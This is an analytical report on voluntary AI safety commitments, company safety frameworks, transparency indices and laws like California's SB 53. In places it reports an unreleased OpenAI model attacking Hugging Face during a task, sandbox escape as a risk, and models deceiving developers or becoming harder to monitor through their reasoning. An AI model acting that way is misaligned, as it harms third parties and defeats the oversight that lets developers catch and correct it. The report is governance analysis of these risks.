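xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a model card about six weeks later. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission in public. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, answered that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but at that point outsiders had no results to read. xAI had never signed the White House commitments, and the Seoul text did not require a card for each model. The company had therefore ignored an industry custom more clearly than it had broken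 a promise.

Only Google's case looks like a breach of a specific promise to publish, though critics often treat these three cases alike. Since January 2026, California law has required large frontier developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they deploy it, so a late report can now be illegal.

A report published on time can still omit important tests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, describes "gaping holes" in xAI's evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The evaluations included no data on whether xAI's models could carry out AI research, an ability that several rivals test for.

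### The frameworks promised at Seoul

The safety frameworks promised at Seoul were due by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. That day, Hersey (2025) reported in *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears* that companies had started to publish.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies that had published a framework by December 2025. Ten of them were among the 16 original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two, Magic and Nvidia, joined later. At most ten of the original signatories therefore met the deadline, unless a company published a framework and then withdrew it.

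At most nine signatories had a finished framework on time, because xAI had only a draft in February 2025. It promised a revised version within three months, missed that deadline too, and published the final text in August.

Six original signatories were missing from the December list: IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Some may have had internal policies, or may have published documents that METR did not count as frameworks. But in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, using evidence collected until about 16 months after the deadline, reported that Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, still had not published a framework. It also urged Mistral AI to publish a full one.

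Some published frameworks also lacked the thresholds or the promises to halt that the Seoul text called for. According to METR, of the ten original signatories with a framework, eight had thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine had conditions for halting deployment and six had conditions for halting development.

Only six of the 16 had all three elements: Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This count is slightly too strict, because a company can define a threshold by likely harm instead of model capabilities. By mid-2026, four of these six had weakened or dropped their promises to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute.

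According to Hersey, Lisa Soder, a researcher at the policy organisation Interface, told the Paris summit that the early frameworks contained too many phrases such as "we may decide". The final version of xAI's framework has the same weakness, describing thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". A company can meet the deadline with such a framework, but outsiders would struggle to show that the company had broken it.

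The companies also disagreed about which risks the frameworks should cover. Most concentrated on biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. Cohere wrote mainly about malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Its head of research, Sara Hooker, told the summit that Cohere had focused on privacy and security while others dealt with "more sci fi, long-term risks". The Seoul text was about severe risks, though Cohere's choice may suit its business customers. A reader can't compare Cohere's safeguards with OpenAI's if the two companies guard against different risks. Hooker thought the OECD's common questions might help.

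### Answers to the OECD questionnaire

The common questions helped less than Hooker hoped. Bogen and colleagues read the first 24 reports and found them hard to compare, partly because they covered different things. Thirteen described practices across the whole organisation, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on models. Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers of AI systems and six mainly as users, and the rest combined the two roles or took another approach.

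The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents, and some organisations gave a link instead of an answer. Large companies with many existing documents used links this way more than small ones. The linked pages may change after the OECD posts a report, so later readers may not be able to see what the company originally said.

Much of the vagueness came from the form's questions, many of which covered whether an organisation did something but not how. Companies answered questions about privacy, for example, by saying that they had privacy policies, but said little about how they removed personal details from training data or protected what users typed into a model. Answers about who was responsible for managing risks were even less informative.

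Most organisations also did not separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. They described safety tests but rarely gave numbers, such as error rates, that would help a reader judge the results. Some frontier developers referred readers to their system cards and safety frameworks and were vague about how their policies worked in practice. Their questionnaire answers added little to what they had already published. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies under heavy public scrutiny may give less detail even though they have the staff to give more.

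Preparing the report helped organisations decide who was responsible for what, find gaps, bring scattered policies together and agree on terms. Some small companies used the report as advertising, to show customers that their controls were more mature than their size suggested. Other possible benefits included public trust, recruitment and a chance to influence later rules.

The study doesn't count the organisations that reported each gain, so it is unclear how common these gains were. The 110 survey answers can't settle this either, because the researchers recruited people through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and the largest group to answer was other researchers, who had mostly not filed anything. The survey is therefore better evidence of how well the field knew the questionnaire than of the questionnaire's effects on companies.

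Brookings, which published the study with the Center for Democracy and Technology, receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all of which have filed reports. One author has since joined Amazon's cloud business. The study is critical enough of large developers that these links probably didn't distort its main findings, but they are a reason for some caution about its more favorable remarks on the benefits of filing.

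### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have produced since 2023, is the best long-running record of what developers disclose. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people can build many products on. The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how a company made a model, what the model is like, and how people use it.

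*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), the third edition of the index, reports that the average score rose from 37 to 58 and then fell to about 41.

| Edition | Companies scored | Who gathered the information | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
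| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six | 40.7 | 95 |

In the first edition, the researchers searched for public information themselves and let companies dispute the scores. OpenAI scored 48, Google 40, Anthropic 36 and Amazon 12, according to Fortune (2023). For the second edition, the researchers asked each company to fill in a report that they would then publish. Companies revealed new information on 16.6 indicators on average, which explains much of the rise in scores. Transparency did improve, since the indicators were the same and the new information became public. It seems to have improved because the researchers asked specific questions, which no code of the time did in comparable detail.

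The fall in 2025 is much harder to interpret, because the researchers kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged. They adapted another 36 from the old list and wrote 55 new ones.

If companies in 2025 had satisfied 58% of the 45 kept or adapted indicators, the same share as they had of the old list, they would have earned about 26 points. To reach the actual average of 40.7, they would have needed about 15 more points from the 55 new indicators, or roughly 27% of them. So the average could have fallen by 17 points without any company withholding anything it had disclosed before.

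The researchers also made several of the adapted indicators stricter. A company used to get a point for a loose description of what its model could do, but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model for. Other changes made the test easier, such as asking only for the five largest data sources of each kind. Both Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* and Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) mention the changed criteria when reporting the fall, but their headlines do not.

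The evidence of decline is better for particular companies. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, while Amazon's fell only two points and Google's six. All three faced the same new list and filed their own reports, so the new list alone is unlikely to explain Meta's drop. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but it did not do so in 2025.

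The number of companies filing reports also fell, from fourteen in 2024 to seven in 2025. Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to file, although all five had signed the White House commitments, which promised public reporting. One company told the researchers that its team was too busy. Another said that this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for a company that sells to businesses, even though the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell to businesses.

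The drop in the number of company reports probably lowered the scores. Mistral AI filed a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score fell from 55 to 18. For the six companies that filed nothing, the researchers searched by hand and also ran an AI agent. On average, the agent found useful material they had missed on 13 indicators per company. Companies gained almost ten points on average by correcting or adding information after seeing their first scores. The White House study also relied on searches of public documents, and probably missed some evidence too.

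Better definitions seem to make scoring more consistent. The scorers of the 2025 index agreed on 89.4% of their first judgements, compared with 75.6% in the White House study, although two researchers worked on both. The index team could write its own indicators, while the White House study had to take them from the wording of the commitments.

The large frontier developers did less well in the 2025 index than in the White House study. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to seek a high one. OpenAI and Anthropic, the top two in the White House study, each earned at most three of the 34 points for disclosing how they built their models, including training data, computing power and cost. The White House commitments did not ask for this information, so a company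 can keep its promise to report and still reveal almost nothing about how it built a model.

In the index, signatories of the EU code scored slightly higher than companies that hadn't signed, mostly because they published more about how people may use their models. But the researchers scored models that companies had chosen as of May 2025, and the EU didn't publish the code until July, so the code can hardly have caused much of the difference. Scores also varied widely among signatories. IBM scored 95 and Mistral AI 18, although both had signed the whole code.

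### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades safety practices as well as disclosure. For its summer 2026 edition, it gave seven experts evidence on nine companies, organized into 37 indicators across six areas. The evidence came from public documents, tests of the models and a survey of the companies. The experts graded each company in each area, choosing their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

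Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports their scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, on a scale where an A is worth 4. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral AI failed. No company scored above a C− for its plans to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The experts also complained that safety frameworks, though fuller than before, sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release.

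The same three companies led the previous edition in December 2025, also with grades of C+ or C, according to Fortune (2025). Meta has since risen from sixth place to fourth, and xAI has dropped from fourth to seventh. The institute credits Meta with a more detailed safety framework.

These grades depend on judgement much more than the transparency scores do. The institute doesn't publish the individual grades, so an outsider can't see how much the experts disagreed. The panel includes several people who have publicly argued for stricter control of AI. A different panel might have graded more generously overall, but it would be less likely to change the order of companies as far apart as Anthropic and xAI.

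Signing a code is a poor predictor of a company's grade. Mistral AI signed the Seoul commitments and the whole EU code but ranked last, while Meta rejected the EU code, never answered the OECD, and ranked fourth. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google joined every major code and ranked in the top three, but that doesn't show that the codes made them safer or more open. Anthropic, for example, published the first safety framework in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul signatories promised to write one.

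## How codes go out of date

A code can lose force without anyone breaking it. Models may change until the code's wording no longer fits them, or signatories may rewrite their promises. The government that convened it may leave office, and important members may withdraw. A law may replace the code, which can mean the code succeeded.

### When models outgrow the text

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) applies its promises about particular models only to new models that surpass "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 among its examples of that frontier. "Current" could mean July 2023 or the day a company releases a new model. Three years later, the promises cover far more new models under the first reading than under the second.

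Suppose the industry's best model scored 50 on some capability scale in July 2023 and today's best scores 100. A developer whose best model scores 80 releases a large model that scores 90 and a small one that scores 60. The code covers both if its threshold stays at 50, but neither if the threshold rises with the industry's best model. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), compares each new model with its developer's previous best, so it covers only the large model.

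The July text is more naturally read as setting a bar that moves with the frontier. OpenAI's release of GPT-4.1 without a system card in 2025 was consistent with the text only on that reading. GPT-4.1 was behind the frontier in 2025 but much more capable than the 2023 version of GPT-4, so a fixed bar would have required OpenAI to publish a report.

The September wording has a different gap, which has widened since. It refers to the most advanced model a company has "produced" rather than released. Taken literally, this lets a company keep its strongest model in-house and release a slightly weaker one without having to report on either. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this, but the distinction mattered less in 2023, when a developer's best model was usually on sale or about to be.

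The drafters of the 2023 promises anticipated some of the dangers of 2026. Companies promised to test how their systems use tools and interact with other systems, and whether a model could copy itself, but only for major public releases. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes how an unreleased OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to complete a task. A company could have kept all its 2023 testing and reporting promises without telling the public anything about such a model.

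Only one of the eight commitments dealt specifically with unreleased models, and it was about protecting their weights from theft. It didn't cover what a company might do with a powerful model it kept for its own staff. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as models become more capable.

The 2023 text also predates a supervision method developers now rely on. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers read these steps to catch a model that is planning to cheat. This check weakens if the steps become unreadable or stop reflecting what the model is doing. In 2023 companies promised to research how AI systems reach decisions, but not to tell anyone if their models became harder to monitor.

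| Concern in 2026 | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that act outside their test environments | Tests of tool use and self-copying before major public releases | Depends on each company's own thresholds | Loss of control is a named risk; serious incidents go to the AI Office | Controls cover a model that breaks into systems on its own |
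| Models used only inside the company | Protection of the weights from theft | Risk assessment over a model's life, but no report on each model | Covers the development of models meant for the EU market; largely misses models that never reach it | Controls apply during training |
| Reasoning that is harder to monitor | General research on how models reach decisions | No specific promise | Readable reasoning is one example of an emerging safeguard | Controls monitor alignment, with no mention of reasoning |

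The newer texts cover more of these concerns, but most of the disclosures they add go to regulators and boards. The public would learn little from any of the four about a model that a company used only internally.

A company's safety framework can also go out of date, because its thresholds depend on tests that may become less informative as models improve. When Anthropic wrote its first framework in 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. Announcing a new version, Anthropic (2026) noted that models could now browse the web, run code and operate computers. Its models had also passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available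 by the time such trials finish.

OpenAI had a different problem because its framework was incomplete. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company promised to halt further development of any model with a "Critical" level of hacking ability until it had specified adequate safeguards, which it had not yet done. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might reach that level and paused work on it. It was also rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had crossed the threshold, and described stronger safeguards for its release.

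The threshold evidently had some effect, since OpenAI stopped work it would otherwise have continued. But OpenAI had to set the missing standard when the model was nearly finished and the company had the strongest commercial reason to set it low. A framework is more credible if the company specifies its safeguards before it has a model that needs them.

The 2025 framework also gave little weight to models acting on their own. OpenAI set fixed thresholds for hacking and biological weapons, but it listed long-range autonomy only as a subject for research because it thought the area was not yet mature enough for a firm rule. It did warn that a model with both autonomy and strong hacking skills might get around a sandbox, the sealed environment where developers test models. The Hugging Face attack came 15 months later.

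### When signatories rewrite their promises

A company can change its own framework more easily than a shared code, because nobody outside has to agree. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause and changed much else, as Williams and Freund show by comparing it with the earlier versions.

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
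|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment of models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | Delay only in certain situations that depend on rivals |
| Careless rivals | A footnote allowed weaker safeguards if a rival was about to reach a threshold without equivalent ones | Anthropic starts from more modest promises and strengthens them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead |
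| Protecting model weights from hostile states | A requirement at a future capability level | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that does AI research | A written safety case once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | A higher threshold, with no promise of such a case |
| Overall assessment of risk | No regular report across all models | A public Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some internal models |

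Anthropic's main reason was that other developers might not follow its example. It argued that if it paused while rivals continued with weaker safeguards, the most careless companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said governments had become less interested in safety rules, and that one company might be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report from RAND, an American research organisation, which described the highest standard of protection for model weights as "currently not possible".

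These are serious reasons, but Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It withdrew the promise because it expected the promise to conflict with its competitive position, though no rival had yet forced it to choose between them.

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead over every competitor, the delay lasts until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, the delay lasts until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race that includes a careless or secretive rival, which is probably the usual case because the American developers are so close together.

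Anthropic apparently had no rule requiring its six-week delay in November 2026. In April it had clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. Outsiders can't rely on it to go beyond its written commitments again.

Williams and Freund initially disliked the rewrite but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it but used the footnote to avoid it, or dropped it and explained why, and they preferred the last option. They had always thought a pause unlikely, and the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a halt.

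They also argued that the public had lost a warning sign. If Anthropic had released a dangerous model in breach of its pause commitment, journalists and regulators would have noticed. A Risk Report that admits to a high risk and then defends the release is unlikely to cause the same reaction. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the new reports. By mid-2026, other Seoul signatories had weakened or dropped such promises too, though not necessarily because Anthropic had.

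Smaller edits can also change what a promise requires. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed in its revision log (Anthropic, 2026) that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, the month its stricter security standard first took effect, it narrowed that standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders and called the change a minor revision.

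Some edits made the policy stricter. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. The log therefore shows changes in both directions. It also shows that Anthropic can loosen a rule it finds difficult, and that outsiders can see when it has done so.

OpenAI took a different approach to the problem of careless rivals. When it updated its framework in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set itself four conditions:

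- confirm rigorously that the risks had changed
- acknowledge the adjustment in public
- judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards at a more protective level

OpenAI's clause leaves its ordinary requirements in place until a rival acts, whereas Anthropic reduced its promises in advance. OpenAI must also announce any adjustment, which is useful because the public would learn of it at the time. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions hold. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared, and to OpenAI no longer requiring tests of whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy.

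If several developers adopt such clauses, the one with the weakest safeguards can lead the rest to weaken theirs. Suppose three developers have safeguards worth 10 points each, and one of them releases a model with safeguards worth 4. The other two could lower theirs to 5 and still be more protective than their rival. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should limit this, but a company could argue that its own small reduction hardly matters once a worse model is on the market. In August 2026, however, OpenAI tightened its controls after the Hugging Face attack.

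### When the convener changes or members leave

A code loses its sponsor when the government backing it leaves office. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody revoked the 2023 commitments, because they were company promises rather than presidential orders.

When the Biden administration announced the commitments, it promised to keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities. That administration left office in January 2025, and its successor had no reason to promote a rival party's achievement. The text is now on an archived copy of the Biden White House website. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card in March 2025, the best-known official complaint came from British parliamentarians rather than US officials.

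The effect of the change of government is hard to judge. No official had checked compliance under Biden either, and several large developers continued to publish system cards under Trump. Losing a weak convener does less harm to a code than losing a strong one. But the 2023 commitments depended almost entirely on public attention, and a president can attract more of it than a group of researchers can.

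The European Union's code against disinformation shows what can happen when a prominent member leaves. The Commission developed the code in 2018 with technology and advertising companies, after public alarm over the misuse of Facebook data and Russian interference in the 2016 American election. Facebook, Google and Twitter joined that year, and Microsoft and TikTok followed. The signatories' promises included acting against fake accounts and cutting the advertising revenue of people who spread falsehoods. Each could choose which commitments to accept, and each reported annually on its own performance.

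A stronger version of the code followed in June 2022, with 34 signatories and many more detailed measures. Four months later Elon Musk bought Twitter, since renamed X, and in May 2023 he withdrew the company from the code, which had no penalty for leaving. The Commission replied that Twitter would still have legal obligations, because the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, would apply to the largest platforms from August that year.

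The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later over misleading verification badges, the platform's advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The fine was not for leaving the code, but it shows that abandoning a voluntary code doesn't exempt a company from the law that follows it.

In February 2025 the Commission and the national regulators endorsed the disinformation code as an official code of conduct under the Act, effective 1 July. Large platforms that sign it now face yearly audits of the commitments they accept. Regulators can treat compliance as evidence that a platform is managing its risks, and they may hold it against a platform if it refuses to take part without explanation.

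Some companies reduced their promises before the code gained this legal force. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would withdraw from the commitments on fact-checking. Those commitments had been easy to keep on paper, but auditors would soon be able to check them. The EU's AI code has had legal force of this kind from the start, so companies had less reason to accept terms they expected to abandon later. That may partly explain why Meta declined to sign and why xAI signed only one chapter.

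The disinformation code therefore lost an important member and some of its content but became easier to enforce. By contrast, no company has formally withdrawn from the 2023 White House commitments, but the administration that might have reminded companies of their promises has left office.

### When a law takes over

The companies that signed the 2023 commitments intended to follow them until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. The Biden administration called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations. A code has succeeded if a law replaces it and keeps its useful parts, but it has failed if companies use it to prevent regulation, as the theory of forestalling predicts they may.

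Some voluntary schemes exist only to prepare companies for a law. The European Commission's AI Pact, for example, invites companies to comply with the main duties of the AI Act and helps them prepare (European Commission, *AI Act*). Such a scheme should become unnecessary as the legal duties take effect.

Three laws now cover many of the same topics as the codes for frontier developers. One of them, California's SB 53, came into force in January 2026. Another, New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to closely resemble SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

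| Law | Main companies covered | What they must publish | What they report to officials | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days; regular summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
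| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same group | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for the most advanced | A summary of the content used for training | Technical documents on request; serious incidents involving the most advanced models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

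Anthropic cites all three as cases in which governments have begun to require developers to publish safety frameworks. This is accurate for the two states but overstated for the EU, where signatories of the code have to publish at most a summary.

The California law requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. The company may still rewrite the framework, even to lower its standards, but it has to publish a material change within 30 days and explain the reason, which makes quiet changes harder. Under this law, Anthropic could have dropped its pause commitment as long as it gave its reasons, which it did.

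Developers have responded by separating their legal duties from their voluntary commitments. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory duties and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how it meets the California law and the EU code, and kept its Preparedness Framework as the basis for practices that go beyond the law.

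This separation lets a company set ambitious goals without risking a fine each time it misses one, but it also means that the best-known promises may be the least enforceable. A reader who finds a strict rule in a voluntary document has to check whether the company repeated it in the legal one. It is uncertain whether a court would accept the division, and a company could still face a deception claim over what it wrote in the voluntary document.

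The laws also cover some of the newer concerns that the 2023 text left out. California requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models and to send summaries to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months, but the public doesn't see them. The law's definition of a critical incident is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into another company's computers and injured nobody might meet neither test.

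State and EU laws cover only part of the eight commitments of 2023. State laws now require some of the public reporting, and the EU has made labels on AI-generated content compulsory. But these laws don't require developers to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, or to work on cancer and climate change. SB 53 also omits the discussion of fairness and bias that the sixth commitment included. The 2023 text doesn't specify whether a state or foreign law counts as a replacement, so a company could argue that its commitments have ended even if critics think most of them still apply.

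In the EU, model providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set concerned model safety and security, independent evaluations, and monitoring after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, though its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

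The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Anyone can check whether a summary exists, so this was an easy place to start. The number suggests that many providers ignored the duty to publish while nobody could fine them. Some may not have been late, however, because the Act gives companies until August 2027 to comply for models on the market before August 2025.

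These requests are much stronger than the OECD's questionnaire. The Commission can fine a provider for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model, require changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's sale in the EU.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), citing the news site Rapporteur, reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. This difficulty was one of the gaps in the 2023 commitments, and a regulator could raise it without waiting for anyone to amend a text.

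Both companies had signed the EU code in full, so signing evidently doesn't protect a company from difficult questions. The requests are not findings of wrongdoing, and the answers may stay confidential. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, European policy groups urge the EU to follow the requests with evaluations, fines and the removal of models from the market where necessary. So far there is evidence that the law can make companies answer, but not yet that it can make them change a model.

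### Keeping a code current

Conveners have tried several ways to keep codes up to date. These methods differ mainly in how quickly they work and who has to agree to a change.

| Device | Example | How often | Who controls the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scope that moves with the models | White House commitments, September 2023 | With each new model | Nobody has to act |
| A fixed review | EU code | At least every two years | The Commission, with those who help redraft the code |
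| Revisions by the company | Anthropic's policy | Whenever the company chooses | The company's board |
| A repeated report | OECD questionnaire | Yearly | Each organisation |
| A standing group | EU Signatory Taskforce | Continuously | The AI Office and the signatories |
| A review required by law | California's SB 53 | Yearly | State officials recommend changes and legislators decide |

A review date works only if the interval suits the speed of the technology. Suppose the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months. It will have grown eightfold a year after the code is drafted, and 64-fold after two years. A review every two years may be enough for a rule about who signs a report, but not for a list of dangerous capabilities.

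The EU code reduces this problem by leaving the details to documents that companies update more often, so the code itself can stay the same. Signatories assess their safety frameworks at least once a year and update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. This works as long as someone reads the updates and objects when a company weakens its standards, which the AI Office has the power to do.

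Companies can revise their own policies quickly. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions since February, whereas the first version lasted 13 months. Frequent revision keeps a policy up to date with the models it governs, but it also makes the policy harder to use as a standard, because an outsider judging a decision made in May first has to find out which version applied. Anthropic's public log helps, and a code could reasonably require every signatory to keep one.

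A yearly report should show whether a company still does what it described the year before, but companies may stop filing, and those with the most to explain have the most reason to skip a year. Nine of the organisations that answered the OECD's questionnaire in 2025, including Amazon, had not reported again by the end of November 2026, and they faced no penalty. The new form may have delayed some of them.

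The Signatory Taskforce can respond more quickly than a formal review because its members can agree on how to apply an existing measure without changing its wording. If models become harder to monitor, for example, the AI Office could use the group to settle what signatories should report about the problem. But the companies would be helping to interpret rules that they have to follow, and Meta, which didn't sign, would have no part in the discussion.

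The disinformation code has had a similar group since 2022. The Commission chairs it, and its members also include regulators and researchers. Twitter still left the code, and Google still withdrew from fact-checking. A standing group can help willing members interpret an old text, but it can't stop a company from leaving.

California's law requires a state department to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, including its definition of a frontier model. Legislators would still have to make any changes, and they may take longer than a developer needs to release its next model.

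## How outside verification changes what a pledge is worth

Suppose all the companies in an industry sign a pledge, but only half keep it. Knowing that a company has signed doesn't help a customer judge whether it will keep the pledge, because the chance is still 50%. An outside check can help the customer decide which signatories to believe. It can also discourage companies from signing if they expect to fail.

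### What a clean report adds

Suppose an auditor examines every signatory, passes all those that keep the pledge, and catches each breaker with probability *d*. Out of 100 signatories, the 50 keepers get a clean report, and so do 50(1 − *d*) breakers. The chance that a company with a clean report keeps its pledge is therefore

50 / [50 + 50(1 − *d*)] = 1/(2 − *d*)

If *d*, the chance that verification catches a developer that broke its pledge, is 0.6, verification misses 20 such developers, and confidence that a developer with a clean report kept its pledge rises to 71%. If *d* is 0.9, verification misses only five, and confidence rises to 91%.

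An auditor that depends on its clients for income may find a breach and keep quiet about it. If an auditor with a *d* of 0.9 hides half of what it finds, it exposes only 45% of breakers, and confidence falls to about 65%. Honesty can matter more than skill, because an honest auditor that catches 60% of breakers is more useful than one that finds every breach but hides half of them, which would bring confidence only to 67%.

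These figures assume that outsiders know how much the auditor hides. If they think it reports everything, they will be 91% confident when they should be 65% confident.

The industry's record also affects how much a clean report is worth. If 80% of companies keep the pledge and an auditor catches 60% of those that break it, a company with a clean report has a 91% chance of having kept it. If only 20% keep the pledge, that chance is 71%, even with an auditor that catches 90% of breakers.

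### When a check keeps breakers out

A company that intends to break the pledge signs only if the benefit of signing, *b*, is greater than its expected loss, *dL*. Here *d* is the chance that the audit exposes it, and *L* is the resulting loss in reputation, fines or membership. With a benefit of 10 and a loss of 40, the audit has to expose at least a quarter of breakers to deter them from signing.

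An audit that exposes only a quarter of the companies that break a pledge adds little information if those companies sign anyway, since a clean report leaves just 57% confidence that a signer is keeping the pledge. But if companies would lose enough by being exposed, those that would break the pledge either don't sign or start keeping it, and a signature becomes good evidence of compliance. A fairly weak check with a heavy penalty can therefore achieve more than a rigorous check with a trivial one. For example, a company that gains 10 by signing and loses only 5 if exposed will sign even if it is certain to be caught.

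| Audit | Share of breakers exposed | Confidence after a clean report, if breakers still sign | Loss needed to deter a breaker that gains 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50% (no report) | No loss is large enough |
| Finds 60%, reports all | 60% | 71% | 17 |
| Finds 90%, reports all | 90% | 91% | 11 |
| Finds 90%, hides half | 45% | 65% | 22 |
| Finds all, hides half | 50% | 67% | 20 |

Nobody has measured *b*, *d* or *L* for an AI code. Researchers have studied older industries in much more detail, and in one case their data give a rough estimate of *d*.

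### Responsible Care before outside certification

The American chemical industry ran a voluntary code for more than a decade before adding outside certification. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it. It had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them.

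*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) explains that the codes told companies which activities to carry out but not what results to achieve. The pollution code asked for ongoing reductions in waste without saying how large, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. The association had a policy of expelling persistent offenders but had never expelled anyone for failing to meet the requirements. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In the example's terms, *d* and *L* were both close to zero.

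King and Lenox used a federal register in which factories report their toxic chemical releases. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size and sector.

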